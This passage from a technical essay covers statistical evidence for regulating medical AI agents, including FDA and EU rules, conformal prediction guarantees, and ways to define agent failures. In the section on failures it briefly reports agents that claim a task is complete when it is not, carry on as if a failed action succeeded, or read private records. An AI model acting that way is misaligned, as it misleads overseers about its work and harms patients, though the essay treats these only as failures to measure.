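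Ten elements also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent must pass all ten tests, each with a 5% error rate, one that falls short on any of them has at most a 5% chance of passing overall. That protects patients, but a good agent with a 90% chance of passing each test has only about a 35% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent. To have a 90% chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 99% chance on each. For the renewal agent's 90% sensitivity goal, that would raise the number of unsafe requests needed from 239 to more than 400.

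Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for a device with variable outputs. A manufacturer sets these requirements at the start of a design, and acceptance criteria should follow from them. Lenz suggests that the question of how to write them should come before any discussion of risk or testing. A coverage guarantee does not answer this question, because it takes the acceptance threshold as given.

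### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real patients, so the FDA would also want clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, listed here in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on past patient data.
2. Shadow deployment runs it alongside normal care, with its outputs hidden from the people providing that care.
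3. Standardized patient interactions use trained actors.
4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial, follows new patients.

The FDA has said that not every device would need a prospective study. Such a study is the most rigorous approach, but other sources of data are sometimes more convenient for a coverage guarantee. Shadow deployment makes exchangeability more plausible because requests arrive in their ordinary order and mix. Past records are cheaper, and they work well for an agent that decides from the record alone. But if the agent asks questions, the record cannot show how a patient would have answered a question that nobody asked. A shadow agent that cannot talk to patients has the same problem.

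Actors can answer any question, but the developer chooses their scripts. A guarantee calibrated on 300 scripted conversations would apply to future conversations drawn from the same scripts, but real patients may behave quite differently. The FDA would also allow synthetic data to supplement past records where real data is scarce, which creates a similar problem. Clinician adjudication mainly provides labels, so its value for a guarantee depends on how the developer selected the cases.

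A prospective study can also measure what happens to patients after the agent acts. For instance, a developer could use shadow deployment to calibrate the threshold and a prospective study to check the error rate and the rate of hospital admissions.

### Endpoints and sample sizes

Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering two comparators for outputs without a single correct answer: the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or a clinician of median ability. Suppose the FDA chooses the second, and the median clinician stops 92% of unsafe requests. The renewal agent's measured sensitivity of 95% is higher, but its lower bound of 91.7% is not, so the test has not shown with 95% confidence that the agent beats the clinician. The 92% figure is also uncertain, so the developer would do better to test the agent and clinicians on the same requests and calculate a bound on the difference in sensitivity.

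The FDA concedes that some of these designs "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints". An endpoint is the result a study measures to decide whether it succeeded. The agency therefore asks commenters which endpoints to use and how to set sample sizes. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, sees an opening for studies that measure an error rate, with sample sizes calculated as they are for sensitivity and specificity studies. That seems reasonable if the agent's failures are clearly defined and the regulator sets the maximum failure rate and the confidence level.

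The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterward. That could reduce the number of cases a developer needs at the start, although Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past.

### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The deadline was October 19, 2026.

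In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), one of the more detailed industry letters, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because manufacturers might otherwise describe similar devices differently. It also worries that if a small change in wording moves a device into a square of the grid with much heavier requirements, companies may design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber opposes treating software as riskier merely because patients use it.

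The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it says implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks that show where a system performs reliably, where it does not and what uncertainties remain. A coverage guarantee fits this proposal better than the FDA's, because a guarantee needs a defined task and population. A developer could bound how often an agent misses drug interactions, but would have to break "clinical competence" down into cases with right and wrong answers before a bound on it meant much. Under the Chamber's approach, however, an agent could pass every test and still mishandle a situation the tests don't cover.

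Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices because the groups consider the makers best equipped to evaluate them. This is largely right for evidence gathered before release, since a small clinic cannot label thousands of requests. But checking whether a guarantee still holds at a particular clinic requires that clinic's own cases. The American Medical Association (AMA) has separately called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

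Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need more FDA oversight whether or not companies market them for health. MedTech Dive also reported on an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, which drew more than 100 comments. Patients asked for stronger reporting after devices are released, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

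Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Even excellent statistical evidence would not resolve that dispute.

The FDA has not yet turned the comments into policy. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency still planned to develop a policy.

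### The UpDoc clearance

UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, shows how a company can put a conversational agent into a cleared device without statistical evidence about the agent's decisions. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025 (K253281), with the insulin-management system d-Nav as the predicate.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software with a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate "Clinical Service". A healthcare provider sets each patient's insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. Patients report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice, by text or through a connected monitor. The software then computes insulin instructions from the provider's settings.

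The summary does not mention a language model. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had received clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* assumes that the announcement refers to the December clearance and uses a patent to fill in the details. In the patent, a language model conducts the conversation and collects structured information, while a clinical algorithm determines the dose.

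After the August paper, however, MedTech Dive reported that, according to the department's spokesperson, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". This may be because the FDA does not count a device as generative when fixed rules make the clinical decision. The public documents leave this unclear, so developers should be careful about citing UpDoc as a precedent for generative AI.

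It is an even weaker precedent for statistical evidence. The FDA's summary marks both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable". The company instead submitted usability studies with patients and providers, and software documentation that included test protocols and a risk analysis. Future changes must pass all automated tests, keep the dosing logic deterministic and cause no unit conversion errors.

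A 100% pass rate makes sense for the dosing calculation, because deterministic software always gives the same answer to the same input. In a device like UpDoc, a statistical bound would be most useful for the conversation, which is less predictable. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records a glucose level of 150, the dose may be wrong even if the calculation is correct. To show at 95% confidence that such errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 readings, the company would need 2,995 randomly chosen readings without an error. The summary reports no such error rate.

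The developer of the renewal agent could copy part of this design by using fixed rules to block known drug interactions. But if a model decides whether a request is safe, the developer cannot rely on the UpDoc precedent to avoid testing that decision.

MedTech Dive's reporting mentions no later authorization of an agentic device. The FDA has, however, given breakthrough designation, which is not an authorization, to a handful of generative tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. It has also started a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Data from such pilots could be valuable for calibration because they come from ordinary use.

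### The European Union's requirements

The EU has binding rules, while the FDA has so far only asked questions. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to perform consistently throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

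Article 9's wording is closer to that of a coverage guarantee. It requires developers to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit a high-risk system's purpose, then test the system against them. A developer could satisfy this wording with a goal such as "sensitivity above 90% at 95% confidence". The article sets neither a minimum sensitivity nor a confidence level.

Medical software generally counts as high-risk under the Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Under the Medical Device Regulation, that includes software that informs treatment decisions. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software belongs in the highest risk class. An agent that renews prescriptions for blood thinners could well fall into that class. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its assessment under device law, so the device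 does not need a second certificate. Device law sets no general accuracy threshold either, and leaves the manufacturer to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make these duties more concrete. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a developer who follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The AI standards fell behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). It moved the start of the high-risk duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk AI.

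Neither the FDA's paper nor these EU laws set a confidence level or an acceptable failure rate for an agent. A European developer must therefore choose a threshold, defend it to the notified body and declare the agent's accuracy to users. If the renewal agent's developer declared "95% coverage", a hospital could easily take it to mean that the agent stops 95% of unsafe requests. A more useful declaration would give the measured sensitivity with its lower bound and describe the patients and drugs in the test.

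## Choosing a guarantee and stating what it claims

A hospital may also misread "95% coverage" as describing the particular agent it is buying. The basic conformal guarantee is an average over every calibration set the developer might have collected, but that agent's threshold came from just one of them. Other methods give a guarantee about the particular agent, but they need a more cautious threshold or more calibration cases.

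### Split conformal prediction and its proof

The procedure described earlier for the renewal agent is split conformal prediction, named for the split of the labelled data into training and calibration parts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) scores each label by how badly it fits, and the set includes every label that scores at or below the threshold. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the calibration score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

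With 999 cases and a permitted error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. This is the same cut-off as the 50th lowest in the earlier version, where a high score meant a good fit. With too few cases, the required rank does not exist, and every label goes into every set. For example, ten cases at 5% would require the 11th lowest of ten scores. A developer needs at least 19 cases before a set with 95% coverage can exclude any label.

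The proof generalizes the earlier ranking argument. If the requests are exchangeable and the developer fixed the scoring rule before calibration, the score of a new request's correct label is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The threshold has rank k, which is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and the set contains the correct label exactly when its score is among the k lowest. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

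The developer must fix the scoring rule before calibrating. If the developer calibrates two models on the same cases and keeps the one that was more accurate on them, those cases have helped to choose the scoring rule, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why an average is not enough for a regulator

Once the developer has set the threshold, the agent's true coverage is fixed but unknown. It varies across possible calibration sets, and if the cases are independent draws from one population and no scores tie, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The mean of that distribution is the k/(n + 1) from the proof.

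An example with ten cases and a permitted error rate of 10% shows the spread. The rank is 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% exactly when all ten scores come from the best-fitting 85% of the population, which has a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or 19.7%.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly this. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 images of colon tissue to recognize nine tissue types, calibrated it repeatedly on small batches of other images, and measured the coverage from each calibration on a third set of images. With batches of ten and a target of 90%, coverage was below 85% in 19% of the calibrations, even though the average over all batches was above 90%. The shortfall disappeared with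 batches of 200.

The Beta distribution gives the corresponding probabilities for other sizes, again with a target of 90%:

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% | 35% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11.2% | 43% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | under 0.001% | 48% |

More cases make large shortfalls in coverage rare, but not small ones. Even with 1,000 cases, the chance that the agent's true coverage is at least 90% is close to one half. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants coverage of roughly 90%, but a regulator who has set 90% as the minimum would reject a clinical study with the same chance of being wrong.

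Kladny and colleagues note that the usual guarantee suits a clinic that recalibrates with fresh cases before each round of use. Real clinics calibrate once and then use the system on many patients. The renewal agent is also calibrated once and used many times. They also argue that guarantees for a single calibration set are useful only when the set is very large. This seems too pessimistic, because under the formula they cite, 200 cases are enough to claim at least 85% coverage with 98.5% confidence.

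The developer's choice of formula matters, though. Under a simpler bound from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the chance of a shortfall of Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²). For n = 200 cases and a shortfall of five percentage points, this bound is 37%, while the exact probability is 1.5%.

Some methods need surprisingly few cases because they make a weaker claim. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tunes warning systems for drivers and robots so that less than a chosen share ε of unsafe situations occur without an alert, using as few as 1/ε cases. A 5% limit takes 20 cases, whereas an exact binomial bound at 95% confidence needs 59 cases without a miss. Under an ordinary marginal guarantee, however, a system calibrated on 20 independent cases has a 36% chance of missing more than 5% of unsafe situations.

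Another variant, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration and retrains the model for every candidate answer. It can be much worse in this respect. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived scoring rule for which, at a permitted error rate of 10%, coverage is zero for nearly one in ten large datasets, even though average coverage across datasets is still at least 90%. Practical scoring rules may avoid this problem, but an assessor should check which variant the developer used.

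### Adding a stated confidence

The simplest remedy is to keep split conformal prediction but tighten the threshold. Suppose the developer of the renewal agent calibrates on 200 unsafe requests and wants a sensitivity of at least 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the agent would approve 19 of the 200, which leaves a 47% chance that its true sensitivity is below 90%. Tightening the threshold until the agent would approve only 12 reduces that chance to 3.2%.

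The binomial test on 200 unsafe requests also allowed 12 failures, because the two calculations are the same. With the tighter threshold, true sensitivity is below 90% only if 12 or fewer of the 200 requests come from the 10% of unsafe requests that the agent is worst at recognizing, and that number follows a binomial distribution. Statisticians have used this idea, known as tolerance regions, since the 1940s, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) presents split conformal prediction as a version of it. A developer can also start from a chosen confidence and calculate how many calibration cases it requires, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does.

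Stating a confidence level also requires a stronger assumption. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but a guarantee about one calibration set requires independent draws from the same population. Without independence, even a large calibration set may represent future scores poorly.

**Risk-controlling prediction sets** extend the same idea to errors that differ in severity. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the example of an MRI scan, where leaving "stroke" out of the set might carry a loss of 100 and leaving out "normal" a loss of 0.1. The risk is the average loss on future cases. The developer chooses a limit on the risk, α, and a permitted chance of exceeding it, δ. The method starts with the most cautious threshold and relaxes it while an upper confidence bound on the risk stays below α.

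The order of testing prevents the developer from trying many thresholds and keeping a lucky one. Larger sets never increase the loss, so the risk can only rise as the threshold relaxes and the sets shrink. To end up with a threshold with risk above α, the developer would have to get past the point where the true risk is exactly α, and the bound there is wrong with a probability of at most δ.

**Learn then Test** (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) also works when raising the threshold can either raise or lower the risk. The developer fixes a list of thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its risk is too high. The developer may use any threshold for which they can reject this hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. One option is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of thresholds. Another is fixed-sequence testing,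 which tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first one for which the hypothesis can't be rejected.

**Conformal risk control** also handles losses of different sizes, but like ordinary split conformal prediction it bounds only an average over calibration sets. If no loss can exceed B, the method relaxes the threshold for as long as

(total calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

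With 200 unsafe requests, a limit of 10% and a loss of 1 for each wrong approval, the total loss can be at most 19. This matches the split conformal result, including the 47% chance that the true rate of wrong approvals exceeds the limit.

The table compares the methods on the same 200 unsafe requests and the same goal of 90% sensitivity, with a permitted 5% chance of error where the method has one:

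| Method | Wrong approvals allowed among the 200 | Chance that true sensitivity is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction or conformal risk control | 19 | 47% |
| Tightened split conformal prediction | 12 | 3.2% |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets with the exact binomial bound | 12 | 3.2% |
| Learn then Test with fixed-sequence testing | 12 | at most 3.2% |
| Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction for 50 thresholds | 7 | at most 0.05% |
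| Risk-controlling prediction sets with the simplest Hoeffding bound | 2 | under 0.001% |

The Hoeffding bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, but it is stricter than necessary when every case is either right or wrong. Bates and colleagues include it only as an illustration and recommend the exact binomial bound for such cases. An agent allowed 2 wrong approvals under the Hoeffding bound, instead of 12 under the binomial bound, would refer many more safe requests to clinicians, which makes the product worse unnecessarily.

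### What conformal methods add to a binomial test

If the developer locks the agent, including its threshold, and then tests it on new cases, the exact binomial bound gives the regulator a limit on that agent's error rate, however the developer chose the threshold. The bound needs no stronger assumptions than the high-confidence methods above, and a conformal guarantee would add nothing to it.

Conformal methods are more useful a step earlier, when the developer decides how sure the agent must be before it acts. With the high-confidence versions, the developer can use one set of labelled cases both to choose this threshold and to bound the resulting errors. That can save a lot of labelling, since unsafe requests are rare. A regulator could still reasonably insist on a separate test, because the bound is valid only if the developer followed the procedure exactly, and an outsider cannot easily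 tell whether the developer tried several scoring rules first.

### Correct sets and correct actions

We cannot always infer much about an agent's actions from a guarantee about its answer sets. Suppose a dosing agent produces a set of five doses that contains the right one, then picks one of the five. The coverage guarantee holds even if the agent always picks a wrong dose.

The two claims are closer if the agent acts only when its set contains a single answer. An action can then be wrong only when the set omits the correct answer, so 95% coverage limits wrong actions to 5% of all requests on average. *From Debate to Decision*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, applies this rule to a system in which several language models debate a question. The system acts on a set with one answer, escalates a set with several and sends an empty set for review. At 95% coverage, it intercepted 81.9% of the cases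 where the models agreed on a wrong answer. That is much better than acting whenever the models agree, but nearly a fifth of those wrong answers still got through. The theorem guarantees only the coverage of the sets, so it gives no separate limit on the error rate among the answers the system acts on.

Developers should also check what counts as a correct answer. In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study agents that search for information over several turns, sample possible answers and build a set from them. If none of the sampled answers is right, the set counts as correct as long as it includes the label "Can't Answer". This is a sensible way to handle questions the model cannot answer, but it means that coverage no longer measures how often the sets contain the right answer. If the model never samples the right answer to 400 of 1,000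 questions, coverage could still be 95%, although at most 600 sets contain the right answer.

### Errors among the requests the agent decides

For an agent that refers difficult cases, the most relevant error rate is usually the rate among the cases it decides itself, because nobody checks those. That rate can be much higher than the overall rate.

Suppose the renewal agent has 98% coverage and, out of 1,000 requests, decides 200 and refers 800. About 20 of the 1,000 prediction sets lack the correct label. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so if no set is empty, all 20 wrong sets contain a single label and the agent acts on each. It is therefore wrong on about 2% of all requests, but on about 20 of the 200 it decides, or 10%.

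The error rate among decided requests is the overall rate of wrong decisions divided by the share of requests the agent decides. If the overall rate stays at 2%, an agent that decides half of the requests is wrong on 4% of those it decides, and one that decides a twentieth is wrong on 40%. Referring more requests therefore does not make the remaining decisions safer unless the developer also tightens the guarantee.

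Jin, Moon and Zitnik (2026), in *Act or Defer*, found this problem in medical data. Their model predicted from tissue images whether brain tumors had a particular mutation. With standard conformal prediction, 9.6% of the positive calls selected for action were wrong, against a limit of 5%. Their method, StratCP, kept the rate at 4.6%. It first selects the patients whose predictions are reliable enough to act on. It then calibrates the answer sets for the other patients using only calibration cases that it would also have deferred, since those tend to be harder.

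The standard method does not always exceed the error limit. In a test with 39 eye conditions, its error rate among selected patients was 4.0%, and StratCP's was 4.8%. StratCP also selected more patients, about 119 compared with 98. StratCP controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong predictions among those selected. But this is also an average, so a regulator who wants 95% confidence about one agent would need a stronger guarantee.

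Conformal risk control does not directly solve the problem, because the error rate among decided requests can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. If an agent is wrong on 10 of 200 decisions and a looser threshold adds 100 decisions with one more error, the rate falls from 5% to 3.7%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the method can exceed its limit by an arbitrary amount when losses can move in either direction. Replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but can make the agent refer far more requests than necessary. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) instead relies on an approximation that improves as the number of cases grows.

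Learn then Test handles this error rate without an approximation. At each threshold, the developer counts only the requests that the agent would decide and applies the exact binomial bound to them. Suppose the developer has 1,000 labelled requests, wants an error rate of at most 5% among decided requests, and has chosen four confidence thresholds in advance:

| Confidence required to act | Requests decided | Wrong decisions | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
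|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 5.9% |

Fixed-sequence testing starts at 0.99 and stops at 0.80, where the bound exceeds 5%. The developer can therefore use 0.90, at which the agent decides 600 requests and refers 400. A developer who looked only at the observed error rates would have chosen 0.80. With a Bonferroni correction for four tests, the bound at 0.90 would be 5.4%, so the agent could decide only 400 requests.

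*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) compares a threshold based on the exact bound with one based on the observed error rate. The system sends each question to either a cheap language model or an expensive one, and counts an error when the cheap model gets a question wrong that the expensive model would have answered correctly. On school mathematics problems, with a 30% limit on the error rate, the threshold based on the observed rate sent 60% of questions to the cheap model, with an error rate of 31.7% among them. The threshold based on the bound sent only 37%, with an error rate of 28.0%. This is weak evidence that the simpler approach fails, because the test had only about 670 questions above its threshold, and exceeding the limit by 1.7 percentage points could easily be chance. The comparison does show that the extra confidence can mean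 sending far fewer questions to the cheap model.

Uddin and Bauer's procedure also has a flaw that assessors should look for. It starts with the lowest threshold and takes the first one whose bound is within the limit, so it can test many bad thresholds, any of which could pass by luck. Starting with the most cautious threshold and stopping at the first failure avoids this. They mention such a version but did not use it in these experiments.

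For agents, independence may be the hardest condition to meet. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated judge that reads the record of an agent's attempt at a task and decides whether the agent succeeded. The judge rules on the clear cases and leaves the rest to people, so the relevant figure is again the error rate among the cases it decides. In the data, repeated attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together. In one set of web tasks, 512 attempts at 32 tasks carried about as much information as 39 independent attempts.

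On those web tasks, the standard binomial method allowed the judge to decide 98% of attempts with an error limit of 20%. But when Gan and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, the judge's error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of samples instead of the permitted 5%. Methods that are strictly valid for such data did not let the judge decide any attempts. They therefore use an approximate method that estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. This method passed their simulations and their checks on new tasks. With an error limit of 10%, it let their trained judge decide about 30% of tool-use attempts and 59% of attempts on live websites.

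The case against the standard method is less clear than it looks from the 17.5% figure, because that method also stayed within its limit in the simulations. But a developer who submits the approximate method to a regulator should not call it a proven guarantee, since no theorem covers it for a finite number of tasks.

### Wording that each guarantee supports

The data requirements below are minimums. They assume a limit of 5% unless the row states another, 95% confidence where the wording mentions it, and no observed errors.

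| Claim | Assumptions | Data needed | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer sets contain the correct answer, on average over calibrations | Calibration and future cases are exchangeable; the developer fixed the scoring rule first | 19 labelled requests | "On average over calibrations, our method produces sets that contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time." |
| This agent's answer sets contain the correct answer | Cases are independent draws from the population in which the agent will work | 59 labelled requests | "We are 95% confident that this agent's sets contain the correct answer for at least 95% of requests." |
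| The average loss is small, on average over calibrations | Cases are exchangeable; losses lie between 0 and 1 and never rise with a more cautious threshold | 19 labelled requests | "On average over calibrations, our method keeps the expected loss at or below 0.05." |
| The agent rarely takes a wrong action, counting all requests | Cases are independent; the developer scores the actions themselves, or the agent acts only on sets with one answer | 59 labelled requests, including referrals | "We are 95% confident that the agent decides at most 5% of all requests wrongly." |
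| The agent is usually right when it decides by itself | Cases are independent; the developer chose the thresholds and their testing order in advance | 59 requests that the agent decides, or about 300 in total if it decides one in five | "We are 95% confident that the agent is wrong on at most 5% of the requests it decides by itself." |
| The agent stops unsafe requests | Cases are independent draws from the unsafe requests the agent will meet | For 90% sensitivity, 29 unsafe requests, or about 580 ordinary ones if one in twenty is unsafe | "We are 95% confident that the agent stops at least 90% of unsafe requests." |

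## Defining and labelling an agent's failures

Coverage guarantees depend on a count of errors. Errors are simple to count for a diagnostic test, which gives one answer per patient, so each patient falls into one cell of a two-by-two table. An agent's episode doesn't fit such a table because it can include dozens of actions, and the agent may correct a wrong action later or reach the right result in a forbidden way. Before calculating any bound, the developer has to decide what counts as a failure and who will judge it.

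### Steps, episodes or patients

The hypothetical renewal agent misses 5% of unsafe requests, and 50 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, so it wrongly approves 2.5 requests in every 1,000. Suppose each request is a ten-step episode and each wrong approval comes from one wrong step. The developer could then report the same agent's error rate as 0.025% per step or 0.25% per episode. The developer could also report that a patient who renews every month has about a 3% chance of at least one wrong approval in a year, if the errors are independent.

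The episode is usually the best unit for an agent that acts alone, because the patient is affected by the result of the whole episode. Steps also have no fixed size, since one developer might log a database search as one step and another as three. The yearly figure per patient is also useful for drugs that people take for years.

A small error rate per step can also mean a large error rate per episode. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of 50 correct steps in a row is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. For 95% of 50-step episodes to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

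Real steps are rarely independent, so the 61% is not a reliable prediction either. With an average error rate of 1% per step, the share of error-free episodes could be anywhere from 50%, if no episode contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of episodes. For example, suppose the drug database is faulty in one episode in ten, and the agent gets 10% of its steps wrong in those episodes and none wrong in the others. The average is still 1% per step, but about 90% of episodes are free of errors.

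In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that errors carry over from one step to the next. They tested AI models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. On average, about 80% of a model's failures involved tool errors, failed lookups or unmet preconditions from which it did not recover. Sometimes the model continued as if the failed action had worked. Other agents may notice and repair such errors, so that the episode turns out better than its worst step. A developer who tests whole episodes does not have to guess at either effect.

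### Which events count as failures

Li and colleagues judge an episode mainly by its results. Their software compares the final state of the databases with the required one, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. The agent can take any valid route, but it fails if it changes an unrelated record. This is a good way to catch agents that report a task as complete when it isn't. However, an agent could read another customer's private file and still pass, because reading the file doesn't change the databases.

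Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score rule violations separately from success. In simulated customer service, they check the full record of each episode for unauthorized changes, wrong payments, missing identity checks and failures to resist customers who try to get around the policy. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends measuring the whole episode, not only its final result.

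The renewal agent's developer could combine the two approaches:

| Event | Judged by the final result alone | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a dose and corrects it before acting | Success | Success, with the error on record |
| The agent sends an unsafe prescription and cancels it a minute later | Success | Failure, because the pharmacy may already have filled it |
| The agent approves a safe request without checking the patient's identity | Success | Correct decision, but a rule violation with its own error rate |
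| The agent refers a safe request to a clinician | Depends on the test | Unnecessary referral, which lowers specificity |
| The agent approves a safe request and also changes another patient's record | Failure, if the test checks for side effects | Failure |

The main distinction is whether an error had an effect outside the agent before the agent corrected it. A test episode in which a supervisor blocks an irreversible action should also count as a failure if the agent will have no supervisor in use.

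The definition of failure can easily determine whether an agent passes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes end in a wrong result, and in 15 others the agent gets the right result but skips the identity check. The failure rate is 1.0% if only wrong results count and 2.5% if skipped checks count too. A single combined figure would hide the difference between a dangerous prescription and a missed formality. It is better to report both rates, each with its own bound and a goal set in advance.

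*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a related measure, the share of required checks that ran before their deadline. For the renewal agent, the deadline for the drug interaction check is the moment it sends the prescription. If the identity check ran in time in all of 1,000 episodes and the interaction check in only 900, the overall share is 95%, which hides the interaction check's lower rate of 90%. The paper therefore recommends a separate figure for each type of check. The measure does not assess the quality of the checks.

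### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators often run each task several times to see how much an agent's behavior varies. Two summaries of the results are common. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed, and it comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

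pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the renewal agent stops a particular unsafe request in 16 of 20 runs. The estimated chance that it stops the request at least once in five runs is 100%, but the chance that it does so all five times is only 28%. Raising 80% to the fifth power would give 33%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut is too high on average.

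Success at least once is relevant when someone can recognize a good result and discard the bad ones, as a programmer with a thorough set of tests can. A patient whose unsafe renewal is approved does not get another try. Some patients may also repeat a refused request until the agent approves it. If the agent stops an unsafe request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a patient who asks five times has a 23% chance of getting the drug.

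The gap between average success and success on every run is large even for the strongest models. The table includes results from Li and colleagues and from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing tasks. The last column assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every task.

| Model and tasks | Runs per task | Average success | Success on every run | Success on every run if all tasks were equally hard |
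|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, business | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | under 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, auditing | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, auditing | 8 | 28% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| Kimi K3, auditing | 8 | 29% | 0% | under 0.01% |

Most of the models succeed on every run of a task far more often than predicted in the last column, because some tasks are easy for them and others are nearly impossible. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 have almost the same average on the auditing tasks, but Gemini reliably solves nearly a fifth of them, whereas Kimi reliably solves none. If the developer could identify in advance which tasks Gemini solves reliably, a regulator might allow it to do only those.

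### How much information repeated runs provide

Ten runs of one task provide less information than one run each of ten tasks. The within-task correlation, r, measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is 0 if every task has the same chance of success and 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails. For M tasks with N runs each, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent runs that would be equally informative, is

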